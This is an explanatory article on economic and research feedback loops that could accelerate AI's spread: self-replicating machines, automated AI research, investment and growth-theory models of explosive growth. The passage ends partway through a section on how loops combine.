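# Feedback loops that could speed AI's spread through the economy: self-replicating machines and automated research

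## What the feedback loops are

Artificial intelligence (AI) already does some of the work people are paid to do, and economists and AI researchers disagree about how fast it could take over the rest. One view is that AI will spread as earlier technologies did, with firms and households buying the new equipment, learning to use it, and stopping once they have enough. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an overview from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses the example of electric lighting, which mattered a great deal but did not lead households to keep buying more lights in a self-sustaining cycle. The rival view is that AI could be different because AI and the machines it controls could help make more AI and more machines. People who hold this view still disagree widely about timing. Some expect a decisive burst of AI progress lasting 3 to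 12 months, while others expect a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years.

The disagreement depends on feedback loops, which are processes whose output becomes an input to their own next round. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that most technologies arguably contain some, so finding one does little to settle the disagreement. A loop's effect depends on how much each round adds and how long it takes.

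### The three loops

In the machine replication loop, machines make more machines, along with the energy and materials this requires, without human labour. A farmer who saves part of each wheat harvest as seed for the next has a similar loop, except that the farmer still has to sow the seed. In the industrial version, robots would build solar panels, chip factories and more robots, and the new robots would do the same.

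In the research loop, AI does research that yields better AI or better technology, which makes later research faster. A weak form of this loop has existed for decades, with engineers using computers to design faster computers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the strong form, in which AI systems add to the research workforce and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which add to it again.

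Part of the gain is in algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. If similar savings apply to running a model, the same chips can run many more AI researchers. This loop can also be fast, because a company can start using a better program almost immediately, whereas a better chip has to be made in a factory first.

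In the investment loop, higher output or revenue from AI pays for more chips, robots and research, which raise output again. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of an office professional. It might bring in $20 an hour, so its owner would want more chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that this loop can operate inside a single company long before it shows up in national output, and they think it is clearly under way inside companies. But AI companies still get most of their money from outside investors, so the loop currently depends partly on expected revenue.

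Investment also connects the other two loops. Revenue from AI can pay for robots, robots can build chip factories, and the chips can run AI researchers that make the robots cheaper. 80,000 Hours argues that without robots, the research loop would eventually run out of demand. Once everyone has the equivalent of a hundred PhDs checking each small decision, an additional chip would earn less than it costs.

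### Where human labour breaks the loop

Factories already make most of what goes into other factories, and their owners already reinvest, but factories cannot make workers. When output rises, a country can use the extra to build machines while its number of people stays about the same. Doubling a factory's size without adding workers does not double its output.

Economists measure this with elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a standard model in which output has an elasticity of 0.7 with respect to labour and 0.3 with respect to capital, such as machines and buildings. Doubling the capital while the workforce stays the same therefore multiplies output by $2^{0.3}$, about 1.23. The next doubling of capital costs twice as much and again adds only 23%. If the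 workforce also doubles each time capital does, output doubles too ($2^{0.7} \times 2^{0.3} = 2$), which is enough to pay for another doubling of both.

Population growth once supplied the missing half of the loop. More food kept more people alive, and they grew more food and found better ways of growing it. According to rough figures in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), the human population took about 1,100 years to go from 200 million to 400 million, 660 years to double again, and then 140, 60 and 40 years for the next three doublings. During the twentieth century, population growth slowed in middle- and high-income countries, and higher output no longer yielded more people, though it still yields more machines. If AI systems and robots could stand in for workers, investment could buy labour as well as capital, which would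 complete the loop.

Very fast growth depends heavily on that "if", but regulation and slow-to-expand inputs such as land and energy would constrain even a perfect robot. Erdil and Besiroglu, who put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth this century at about even, count both constraints among the credible objections. 80,000 Hours holds that most arguments against very fast growth are really arguments that such machines will not exist, which seems too hasty given these constraints.

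### Fading, steady and accelerating growth

Growth can still fade in a closed loop. In a small example from Davidson and colleagues, 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, of which 2 are reinvested as new input, so inputs grow by 1%. Once inputs reach 400, their growth rate depends on how much output has risen. If output has doubled to 40, reinvesting the same tenth adds 4 units, which is 1% again. Growth at the same percentage every round is exponential. If output has reached only 30, the tenth adds 3 units and growth slows to 0.75%. If output has reached 50, it adds 5 units and growth rises to 1.25%.

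Doubling times make such differences easier to see. A quantity that grows continuously at rate $g$ multiplies by $e^{gT}$ over $T$ years, and setting this equal to 2 gives

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{g} \approx \frac{0.69}{g}.$$

The doubling time is 23 years at 3% growth a year and 2.3 years at 30%. (Official statistics compare one whole year with the next, and a 30% rise measured that way means a doubling time of 2.6 years.) The formula also converts doubling times into growth rates. A population that doubles in 1,100 years is growing by 0.06% a year, and one that doubles in 40 years by 1.7%.

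Here are three quantities that all start at 1 and all take two years over their first doubling:

| Path | Successive doubling times (years) | Reaches 2 | Reaches 4 | Reaches 8 | Reaches 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | 2, 4, 8, 16 | year 2 | year 6 | year 14 | year 30 |
| Steady exponential | 2, 2, 2, 2 | year 2 | year 4 | year 6 | year 8 |
| Accelerating | 2, 1, ½, ¼ | year 2 | year 3 | year 3.5 | year 3.75 |

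On the fading path, the quantity keeps growing by half a unit every year, but that is a shrinking percentage of the total.

Writers use the phrase "explosive growth" in two ways. Erdil and Besiroglu apply it to growth of 30% a year or more, while others reserve it for growth whose rate keeps rising. Doubling every two years means growing by a steady 41% a year, which meets only the first definition. Machines that only copied themselves could produce steady growth, perhaps at a very high rate. If they also did research that improved the copies, growth could accelerate.

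The accelerating row comes from a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord (2026) revisits in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In the model, AI does the research that keeps computers getting faster. Each doubling of computer speed makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The times add up to four years, at which point the formula gives infinite speed. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Each round of the loop takes some physical time, for instance to train a model or make new chips. He shows that unless that time can shrink towards zero, growth cannot reach infinity by any fixed date, though it may still be faster than any exponential.

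How fast a feedback loop grows depends partly on how long each round takes. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) illustrates return on reinvestment with the first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The reaction took two minutes to double because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the undelayed neutrons alone had multiplied by the same factor, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

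### Good's argument and its gap

Early versions of both machine loops appeared in the mid-twentieth century. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how an automaton could build a copy of itself. The classic statement of the research loop comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed educating a machine, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

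Three years later, Good (1965) gave the argument its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

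The last step does not follow, because the premises don't establish how much better each new machine will be. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor designs one that is 5% better still, the next improvement is 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good requires, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. The argument needs the extra premise that an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The philosopher David Chalmers, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, called this the "proportionality thesis".

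An editor of the 1962 volume had already warned, in a note to Good's chapter, that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good AI would need a very long time to make progress on them. Good considered the possibility of a ceiling on machine intelligence and thought it unlikely. But even without a ceiling, the explosion can fail if improvements get harder to find.

Each further improvement takes more research effort than the last, which economists call diminishing returns to research. People pick the easy ideas first, and researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. Computer chips are the standard example. 80,000 Hours, drawing on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, reports that the research effort behind the chip industry's regular doublings has risen 18-fold since 1971.

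Automated AI research speeds up if the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the work. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers take a year to double their own efficiency, so that the same chips can then run 2,000 of them. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, every doubling takes a year and progress is steady. If each takes three times as much work, the next doubling takes 18 months and the one after that takes 27, because 4,000 researchers then face nine times the original work. If each takes only one and a half times as much work, the next two doublings take nine months and just under seven months. Chan and colleagues summarise this balance as the return to research, which is the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of total research effort. In their analysis of fully automated AI research, progress accelerates as long as that number stays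 above 1.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, and finds that the crossover to self-amplifying progress need not come at any particular level of AI ability. This counts against Good's view, because an ultraintelligent machine could arrive without an explosion, and self-amplifying progress could begin with AI that falls well short of ultraintelligence. It could even begin across a whole industry when no single company has reached the crossover, provided that companies share their improvements.

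Yudkowsky gives reasons to expect either result. For many problems in computer science, each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, which suggests a fizzle. On the other hand, evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and people have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves larger or faster brains. He calls the evolutionary comparison incredibly oversimplified, and neither point is based on measurements of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation from recent data on AI. They concluded in September 2026 that the loop was not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning a growth rate that keeps rising without any increase in outside inputs such as human labour. They also thought the loop was getting stronger.

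### Kinds of evidence

Calculations like that one are only part of the evidence. Growth theorists work out what would follow if machines could replace workers or researchers, and how much a few hard-to-automate tasks could slow the rest, but their equations cannot show that such machines are possible. Industrial statistics help to bound the speed of a replication loop, and engineers' attempts at self-copying machines show how much of such a loop anyone has built. For the research loop, the evidence includes statistical estimates of how much progress extra effort produced in the past, measurements from inside AI companies, and examples from other sciences in which one stage of discovery suddenly became faster. Economic growth has accelerated before, but never because of AI, and the current boom is still short. Forecasters have to use judgement to combine this evidence, and they disagree.

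## Growth theory: machines that make more machines

Economists have used the Solow–Swan model since the 1950s to work out how much growth an economy can get from investment. Each year people save a share $s$ of output $Y$ and turn it into capital, while a share $\delta$ of the existing capital $K$ wears out, which economists call depreciation. Capital therefore grows at the rate

$$g_K = \frac{s}{K/Y} - \delta.$$

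$K/Y$ is the capital-output ratio, the number of years of output that the capital stock is worth. If the ratio is 3, people save 25% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year, then capital grows by 25%/3 − 5%, or about 3.3%, a year.

That pace cannot last while the number of workers stays the same. With the elasticity of 0.3 from the earlier example, 3.3% more capital yields only 1% more output. The ratio of capital to output therefore rises, and each year's saving adds a smaller percentage to the capital stock. Growth stops once the ratio reaches 5, because saving a quarter of output is then just enough to replace the capital that wears out. By then capital has doubled and output has risen by about 24%. Even if people saved 75% of output, growth would stop at a ratio of 15, with output only twice its starting level.

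Real economies have kept growing because technology keeps making workers more productive. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), a review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek put that improvement at about 2% a year in developed countries since the Industrial Revolution.

### When machines can do all the work

Now suppose that machines can do everything workers do, including building and running other machines. Twice as many machines then produce twice as much output, so the capital-output ratio stays the same however much capital there is. Output grows as fast as capital:

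$$g = \frac{s}{K/Y} - \delta.$$

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) gives an equivalent formula for a fully automated economy. It has the same form as the earlier equation, but the ratio of capital to output is now constant, so growth no longer fades. With a ratio of 3 and 5% depreciation, saving 25% of output gives growth of about 3% a year indefinitely, and saving 75% gives 20%. An economy that reinvested all its output would grow by 28% a year, its maximum reproduction rate.

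Full automation does not make growth fast by itself, since rich economies already grow at roughly 3%. But it does mean that extra saving raises the growth rate permanently, whereas before it produced only a one-off gain in output. Very fast growth needs much higher saving, or machines that produce more for each dollar they cost.

In a simulation by Korinek and the economist Donghyun Suh, which Latham-Proença takes as a benchmark, each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year (a capital-to-output ratio of 2). Households invest 56% of output and 10% of capital wears out each year, so the economy grows by 18% a year (0.56 × 50% − 10%). Households invest that much because the high return on capital makes them prefer to put off consuming. Latham-Proença does not regard 18% as an estimate, and admits having no credible figure for how much a dollar's worth of robots, data centres, mines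 and power stations would produce in such an economy.

Saving also depends on who receives the income. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages save less than people who live mainly on income from capital, so a shift of income towards owners of capital could raise saving. But wages also fund some investment, and automation could reduce that funding. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) therefore treats machines' technical ability to reproduce as a separate condition from the economy's ability to pay for that reproduction.

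None of this makes growth accelerate. A higher saving rate raises the growth rate once, and the saving rate can't exceed 100% of income, so growth can keep speeding up only if the machines improve.

Trammell and Korinek illustrate this with the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Growth is exponential if that number is fixed, but if it rises, the machines might double in number in the first year and triple in the second. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) similarly finds that growth becomes explosive, meaning its rate keeps rising, if machine productivity increases even weakly with total output.

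### How good the machines have to be

Machines can drive growth on their own only if they are close enough substitutes for people. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above one, growth can continue by adding more of the abundant input, but if it is below one, the scarce input becomes a bottleneck. Trammell and Korinek take today's elasticity between capital and labour to be no higher than one, so AI would have to change what capital can do as well as increase the amount of it.

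The machines don't have to be cheap, however. In an ordinary growing economy, wages rise while the return on equipment stays about the same, so a robot that can do a worker's job will eventually pay for itself at any fixed price. Trammell and Korinek derive the break-even price. For the United States, with roughly $70 trillion in capital and 165 million workers, it is about $1 million for a robot that can do everything an average worker does and wears out no faster than other equipment.

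The loop could also start in one part of the economy. If machines can build machines but people still have to cut hair and nurse the sick, the capital stock can grow exponentially while consumption lags behind. How far it lags depends on how much the extra machines help the hairdressers and nurses.

### An early estimate

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the economist Robin Hanson (2001) estimated how much the transition would speed up growth. His assumptions were deliberately conservative. Doubling every input raised output by only about 70%, and technology improved at a fixed pace however fast the economy grew. In his model, once computers became cheap enough to replace people, investors could expand the workforce as quickly as they liked. Growth in world output then rose from 4.3% to 45% a year, cutting the doubling time from 16 years to 18 months. If jobs that only humans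 could do kept a 5% share of output, the doubling time was 27 months.

Most of that jump comes from the assumption that computer prices halve every two years. Before the transition, cheaper computers help only with the work that ordinary computers do, which has an elasticity of 0.02 in the model. Afterwards, computers also supply the labour, and the elasticity rises to 0.27. If computer prices stopped falling, Hanson's formula would give growth of only about 4.3% after the transition. His result therefore depends much more on labour getting cheaper as quickly as computers do than on copying alone.

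Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience. Lowering the human share of output from 25% to 24.1% cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 24% the growth rate rose continually. This version is too sensitive to be a good guide to actual growth rates, but it shows how a small amount of extra feedback can turn steady growth into accelerating growth.

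### Why automating research alone may not be enough

Trammell and Korinek's main finding is that automating production would raise growth under almost any standard assumptions, while automating research alone might not raise it much. When machines do the production, output buys more machines and more machines are all it takes to raise output. When machines do only the research, people still have to make the goods, and the feedback takes a longer route:

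1. A doubling of technology makes each worker twice as productive, so output doubles.
2. The extra output pays for twice as many research machines.
3. Twice as much research yields less than another doubling of technology, because ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the US economy implies a return to research of about one third, so technology improves by 26%.
4. Output therefore rises by 26%, which pays for 26% more research machines. These improve technology by 8%, and the round after that adds less than 3%.

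Together, these rounds turn the original doubling into a 2.8-fold improvement, and then the process stops. If the population is growing, the same feedback raises the long-run rate of technological progress by half. With population growth of 1% a year, technology would improve by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%.

Trammell and Korinek say "may not" because the return to research could be higher once machines do it, and estimates of that return for chips and software are well above the estimate for the whole economy. Even with a low return, research could speed up for a while as investors put large sums into it. Machines that automate production might then arrive sooner, and after that the acceleration would no longer depend on research alone.

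In other models, adding researchers, whether human or artificial, would not help much. One reason is that experiments may have to be done in sequence. Another is that companies may hold back from investing in inventions that a rival will soon make obsolete.

### Increasing returns

If production and research are both automated, the economy can improve its technology as well as make more copies of its machines. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the best reason to expect growth of 30% a year or more. Their argument depends on increasing returns, meaning that doubling all inputs more than doubles output.

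Doubling every factory and its workforce should roughly double output if technology stays the same. But some of the added workers are researchers, and the better designs they produce can be used in every factory at once, while a machine can be used in only one. With a return to research of 0.32, doubling the research effort improves technology by about 25%, so output rises to about 2.5 times its old level.

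If companies could manufacture workers, and doubling the stock of machines and workers raised output two and a half times, that output would buy two and a half times as many new machines and workers each year. Before depreciation, the stock's growth rate would be a quarter higher than before the doubling, and it would rise again with the next one.

Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth accelerates when

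$$r + d > 1.$$

Here $r$ is the return to research, and $d$ is the elasticity of output with respect to all the inputs that investment can increase. If doubling these inputs doubles output, $d$ is 1, and any positive return to research is enough for growth to accelerate. With $r$ at 0.32, growth accelerates as long as $d$ is above 0.68. Without new technology, $r$ is zero, and growth is only steady and exponential even if $d$ is 1.

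In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu said he finds the argument from increasing returns most persuasive. He likes that the same equations explain why growth accelerated when more food led to more people and why it became steadier once it no longer did. But he said that, by a rough calculation, the data behind the estimate of $r$ amount to only three independent observations. The lack of data matters little if $d$ is 1, but it matters a good deal if scarce land or materials lower $d$.

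Their next argument does without new technology and depends on digital workers being cheap. They calculate that output could grow by 30% a year if

$$c \le s^{10/7} \times \$150{,}000,$$

where $c$ is the cost of an AI system that does one person's work. At 2023 chip prices, and with a middling estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, they put $c$ at about $15,000. The required saving rate is then about 20%, which many countries already reach.

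This result depends heavily on its assumptions. Estimates of the brain's computation vary widely, and a figure ten times higher would require saving all output. The calculation also leaves out robot bodies. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots costing around $100,000 each, and adding one to every digital worker would raise the required saving rate to 83%. The $15,000 also buys about one year of computing, while the model treats it as the one-off price of a worker who lasts. But Erdil and Besiroglu expect chips and robots to get much cheaper, and many jobs need no body.

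The last argument is that automating most tasks quickly could cause a large one-off rise in output, even if people still had to do the rest. A hundredfold rise would mean average growth of 30% a year if it took about 17 years, but only 12% if it took 40.

### The objections they took most seriously

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections and estimated how likely each was to prevent explosive growth. They gave five a 10–33% chance: regulation, slow automation, difficulty controlling AI, inputs that investment cannot increase, and faulty economic statistics. They gave the other four a 1–10% chance: that research might be harder than expected, that people might prefer human-made goods, that earlier technologies did not speed up growth, and that physical laws limit production.

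If five objections each had a 20% chance of succeeding and were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 67%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are not independent. For instance, if AI turned out to be less useful than expected, governments would find it easier to restrict and companies would automate more slowly. The combined chance is therefore lower than 67%.

Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the review, names regulation, slow automation and the difficulty of controlling AI as the strongest objections. Large data centres are easy to find and therefore to regulate. But Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that restrictions would hold for decades, because the potential gains are enormous and the cost of training a given AI system keeps falling. They point out that Britain banned the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers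 from the 1780s to the 1840s but failed to stop either. This precedent is limited because Britain wanted to keep the machines for itself and did nothing to discourage their use at home.

Slow automation could prevent explosive growth even if machines eventually did everything. If output rose ten-thousandfold at a steady rate over 80 years, it would grow by only 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think the transition to full automation would take less than 40 years, based on how much more computing power it would need than the first economically important AI. That estimate could be too short if robots that can work anywhere take much longer to develop than software that can do office work. Companies might also need human supervisors for many tasks if AI systems did not reliably do what people intended.

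The simple formulas assume full or nearly full automation, and all these possibilities weaken that assumption. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report simulations in which growth can pass 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated. But under the same model's default settings, growth reaches 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely.

### Land and raw materials

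Doubling every factory also requires a second set of sites and a second supply of metals and energy. Robots can dig more mines, but they cannot make more land. When a fixed input such as land keeps a constant share of output, Trammell and Korinek find that long-run growth is

$$g_Y = \frac{g_A}{\text{share of the fixed input}},$$

where $g_A$ is the rate of technological progress. Labour acts as the fixed input today, with a share of about two thirds, so 1% technological progress gives 1.5% growth. If machines replaced labour and land had a 5% share, the same progress would give 20% growth.

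If technology stood still, the formula would give zero long-run growth, because land eventually limits copying. But with land's share at 5%, growth would take a very long time to fall that far. In the earlier example with 75% saving, capital starts out growing by 20% a year and would still be growing by almost 13% a year after expanding a thousandfold.

If automated research improved technology, such a small share for fixed inputs would not prevent acceleration either. It would lower $d$ from 1 to 0.95, still far above 0.68. The condition would fail only if fixed inputs' share of output rose to about a third.

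These results assume that land's share stays constant, which requires an elasticity of substitution of one between land and everything else. If the elasticity is lower, land's share rises as machines multiply, and growth falls towards the rate at which people learn to get more out of each hectare or tonne.

Trammell and Korinek think this is unlikely to happen soon. Natural resources account for less than 5% of output, with no clear upward trend, and people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as reaches the ground in sunlight. Erdil and Besiroglu add that built-up areas cover only about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land.

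But past accelerations also ran into limits. Growth sped up roughly thirtyfold after the farming era began, until population stopped keeping pace with output. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of a new bottleneck before the next tenfold acceleration at 40% based on that history alone, then lowered it after looking at land, energy and capital separately. Their figures show plenty of room to expand but are much less informative about how quickly anyone could use it. Energy users find it hard to switch to other inputs at short notice and easier over longer periods, and an economy that doubled every few years would give them less time to adjust.

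## Growth theory: machines that do research

Whether automated research speeds up or fades depends on how quickly the next discovery gets harder to make. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, gave economists the equation they usually use for this. Earlier models had implied that doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the rate of progress. Industrialised countries had in fact hired more and more researchers without growing any faster, so Jones changed the model to allow for increasing difficulty:

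$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology and $\dot{A}$ is the speed at which it rises, so the left-hand side is its growth rate. $R$ is research effort, for instance the number of researchers, and $\delta$ sets the scale.

The exponent $\lambda$ measures returns to effort. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they are only 41% faster, because they partly duplicate one another's work. The difficulty parameter $\beta$ measures how much past progress slows the next step. Each doubling of technology divides the growth rate by $2^{\beta}$ unless research effort rises, so with a $\beta$ of 1 it halves the growth rate. (Some papers write the same equation with $\phi$, which equals $1-\beta$.)

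With a fixed number of human researchers, technology's growth rate falls toward zero whenever $\beta$ is positive. If $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 1, technology improves by the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. Steady growth requires a growing research workforce. Technology then grows at the workforce's growth rate multiplied by $\lambda/\beta$, the return to research.

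The difficulty parameter varies widely between fields. Based on past research effort, Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives values of about 0.2 for computer chips and 3 for the US economy as a whole. If $\lambda$ is 1, the corresponding returns are 5 for chips and one third for the economy.

### When AI supplies the effort

Now suppose that AI does all the research. The research workforce then depends on the number of chips, $C$, and on how many AI researchers each chip can run. If $A$ stands for that efficiency, research effort is $C \times A$, and Jones's equation becomes

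$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

Progress now has two opposite effects on the growth rate. It adds researchers, which raises the rate with exponent $\lambda$, and it uses up the easier ideas, which lowers the rate with exponent $\beta$. If the number of chips stays fixed, growth accelerates when $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, stays steady when they are equal, and fades when $\lambda$ is smaller. The condition for acceleration is equivalent to Chan and colleagues' condition that the return to research must be above 1.

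Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda-\beta}$, so the next doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long. With constant returns to effort ($\lambda = 1$) and a difficulty parameter of $\beta = 0.8$, the return to research is 1.25, and each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last ($2^{-0.2} \approx 0.87$). If the difficulty parameter is 1.25 instead, the return is 0.8, and each doubling takes about 19% longer ($2^{0.25} \approx 1.19$).

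If the first doubling takes a year in every case, efficiency multiplies as follows:

| Return to research | Successive doubling times (months) | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12, 14.3, 17, 20.2 | 3.6 times | 14 times | 29 times |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 times | 32 times | 128 times |
| 1.25 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 | 4.5 times | 183 times | about 137,000 times |

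The three paths would be hard to tell apart after two years with any realistic measure of AI progress, but after seven years they differ by a factor of thousands. A modest error in estimating the return to research can therefore change a forecast from gradual progress to an explosion, and early data would do little to correct the error.

The speed depends on more than the return to research. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.4, the return is again 1.25, but each doubling takes only 7% less time than the last, because duplication slows the acceleration even when it does not prevent it.

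The doubling times in the bottom row add up to 7.7 years, at which point the equation gives infinite efficiency. Ord shows that this infinite result depends on the shape of the equation. In Jones's version, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by a fixed factor. If each doubling instead added a fixed amount to the growth rate, the doubling times would run roughly 12, 6, 4 and 3 months. Growth would outpace any exponential, but efficiency would never become infinite, because the doubling times would add up without limit. Measurements over a few doublings could hardly distinguish the two patterns. Even if the prediction of infinite efficiency is wrong, Jones's equation could describe growth accurately over a wide range before some limit interferes.

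### The jump at the start

Automating research would also cause a one-off jump in speed, because AI researchers would probably far outnumber the human researchers they replaced. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months. It roughly guesses that full automation would cut the doubling time to a month or two.

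The jump could produce a great deal of progress even if growth faded afterwards. In Forethought's example, the first doubling after automation takes one month and the return to research is 0.7, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. AI software still becomes about 30 times as good in just under a year.

Now suppose a larger jump, in which automation raises research effort tenfold, with $\lambda$ equal to 1 and a return of 0.8. Progress starts at ten times its old speed and then slows, but it stays above the old speed until efficiency has risen 10,000-fold. If efficiency was doubling every six months before automation, this would take about two and a half years. Whether the return to research is above 1 therefore matters less in the first two years than it does later. The size of the jump, and how much of it duplication cancels, may matter more.

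All this assumes that AI researchers arrive in large numbers. Forethought points out that the first systems able to do the work might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of a human expert's thinking. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people.

### When AI does part of the research

Research could accelerate before AI does all of it. Jones considers an economy in which machines do a share $\alpha$ of research tasks and people do the rest. Technology raises output, output buys more research machines, and the machines do their share of the next round of research. With constant returns to effort, the steady growth rate of technology is

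$$g_A = \frac{n}{\beta-\alpha},$$

where $n$ is population growth. Suppose that $\beta$ is two thirds and the population grows by 1% a year. Technology improves by 1.5% a year with no automation, 3% if machines do a third of the tasks, and 6% if they do half. At two thirds there is no steady rate any more, and growth keeps accelerating although people still do a third of the work.

Jones is wary of this result. Microscopes, computers and DNA sequencers have automated parts of research for a century or more, and US growth has not sped up. Growth might have slowed without them, but nobody can observe that. Or the tasks left to people may become more important as machines make the others cheap. The formula rules this out by giving every task a fixed weight.

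The simple equation also treats more AI researchers as equivalent to better ones. Ord calls the resulting growth a labour explosion, because the researchers multiply without becoming more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could work on its own intelligence instead if that worked better.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the same simplification is too generous, because it implies that enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research a chip can do on tasks that AI has mastered, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people must still do end up limiting the pace of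 research. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks, leaving less computing power for each. Without more chips or people, progress accelerates only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough.

Ord and Tadepalli disagree less than they seem to, because they start from different assumptions. Ord assumes AI can already do every part of the research, so extra copies are always useful. Tadepalli assumes AI never masters every task, so extra copies are useful only if the list of unmastered tasks keeps shrinking.

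Tadepalli then estimates the return to each kind of improvement from recent AI progress. The return is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must be above 1 for acceleration. Efficiency is therefore probably the limiting factor, and its plausible range is 0.45 to 2.52. Acceleration occurs in 49% of the simulations. The model considers only whether AI can replace human thought in research, and leaves out the chips needed for experiments and for training new models.

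### Software, chip design and chip production

The number of chips would not stay fixed for long if AI also helped to design and build them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides AI development into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, training methods and data. In the chip-design loop, it does the research of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. In the chip-production loop, robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials.

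| Loop | Main delay in each round | Rough odds that it accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip design | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build a new factory | 80% | A hundred-thousandfold, using energy captured on Earth |

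Both the odds of acceleration and the delays increase from the software loop to the chip-production loop. Software has the lowest odds because its return to research seems to be close to 1. For chip improvement, past data suggest that each doubling of research effort yielded about five doublings of computing power per dollar, though some of that effort was equipment and experiments, which AI researchers would not supply. Chip production is largely a case of the machine replication loop, in which any improvement in the robots makes growth accelerate unless raw materials become much harder to extract.

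Forethought estimates a 75% chance of acceleration for software and chip design together, and a 90% chance for all three loops. These odds apply once AI has taken over the work, and they leave out regulation and conflict. The estimates of room for improvement are even rougher. Most of the trillionfold figure for software comes from a guess that AI could eventually learn ten million times as efficiently as a human brain.

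AI would probably take over the loops in the same order. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can record their own staff at work to get training data. Chip researchers work for other companies, often learn their skills through apprenticeship, and have to test their ideas in physical experiments. Chip production requires capable robots, and robotics has advanced more slowly than other areas of AI.

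Forethought considers three sequences plausible. The software and chip design loops might both be too weak to accelerate, so growth would start slowly and speed up as robots build more factories. Software might accelerate by itself but fade after a thousandfold gain, followed by years of slower industrial expansion. Or software might improve a millionfold or more within months, and the resulting AI might find ways to build factories much faster. The third sequence would be by far the most sudden, but it requires very large gains from the software loop, which is the least likely to accelerate.

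### How loops combine

Loops that are too weak to accelerate on their own can do so together. Cunningham and colleagues give a general way to work out when this happens. They draw the economy as a diagram with arrows from each input to whatever it helps produce. Each arrow has an elasticity, and multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives the loop's strength.

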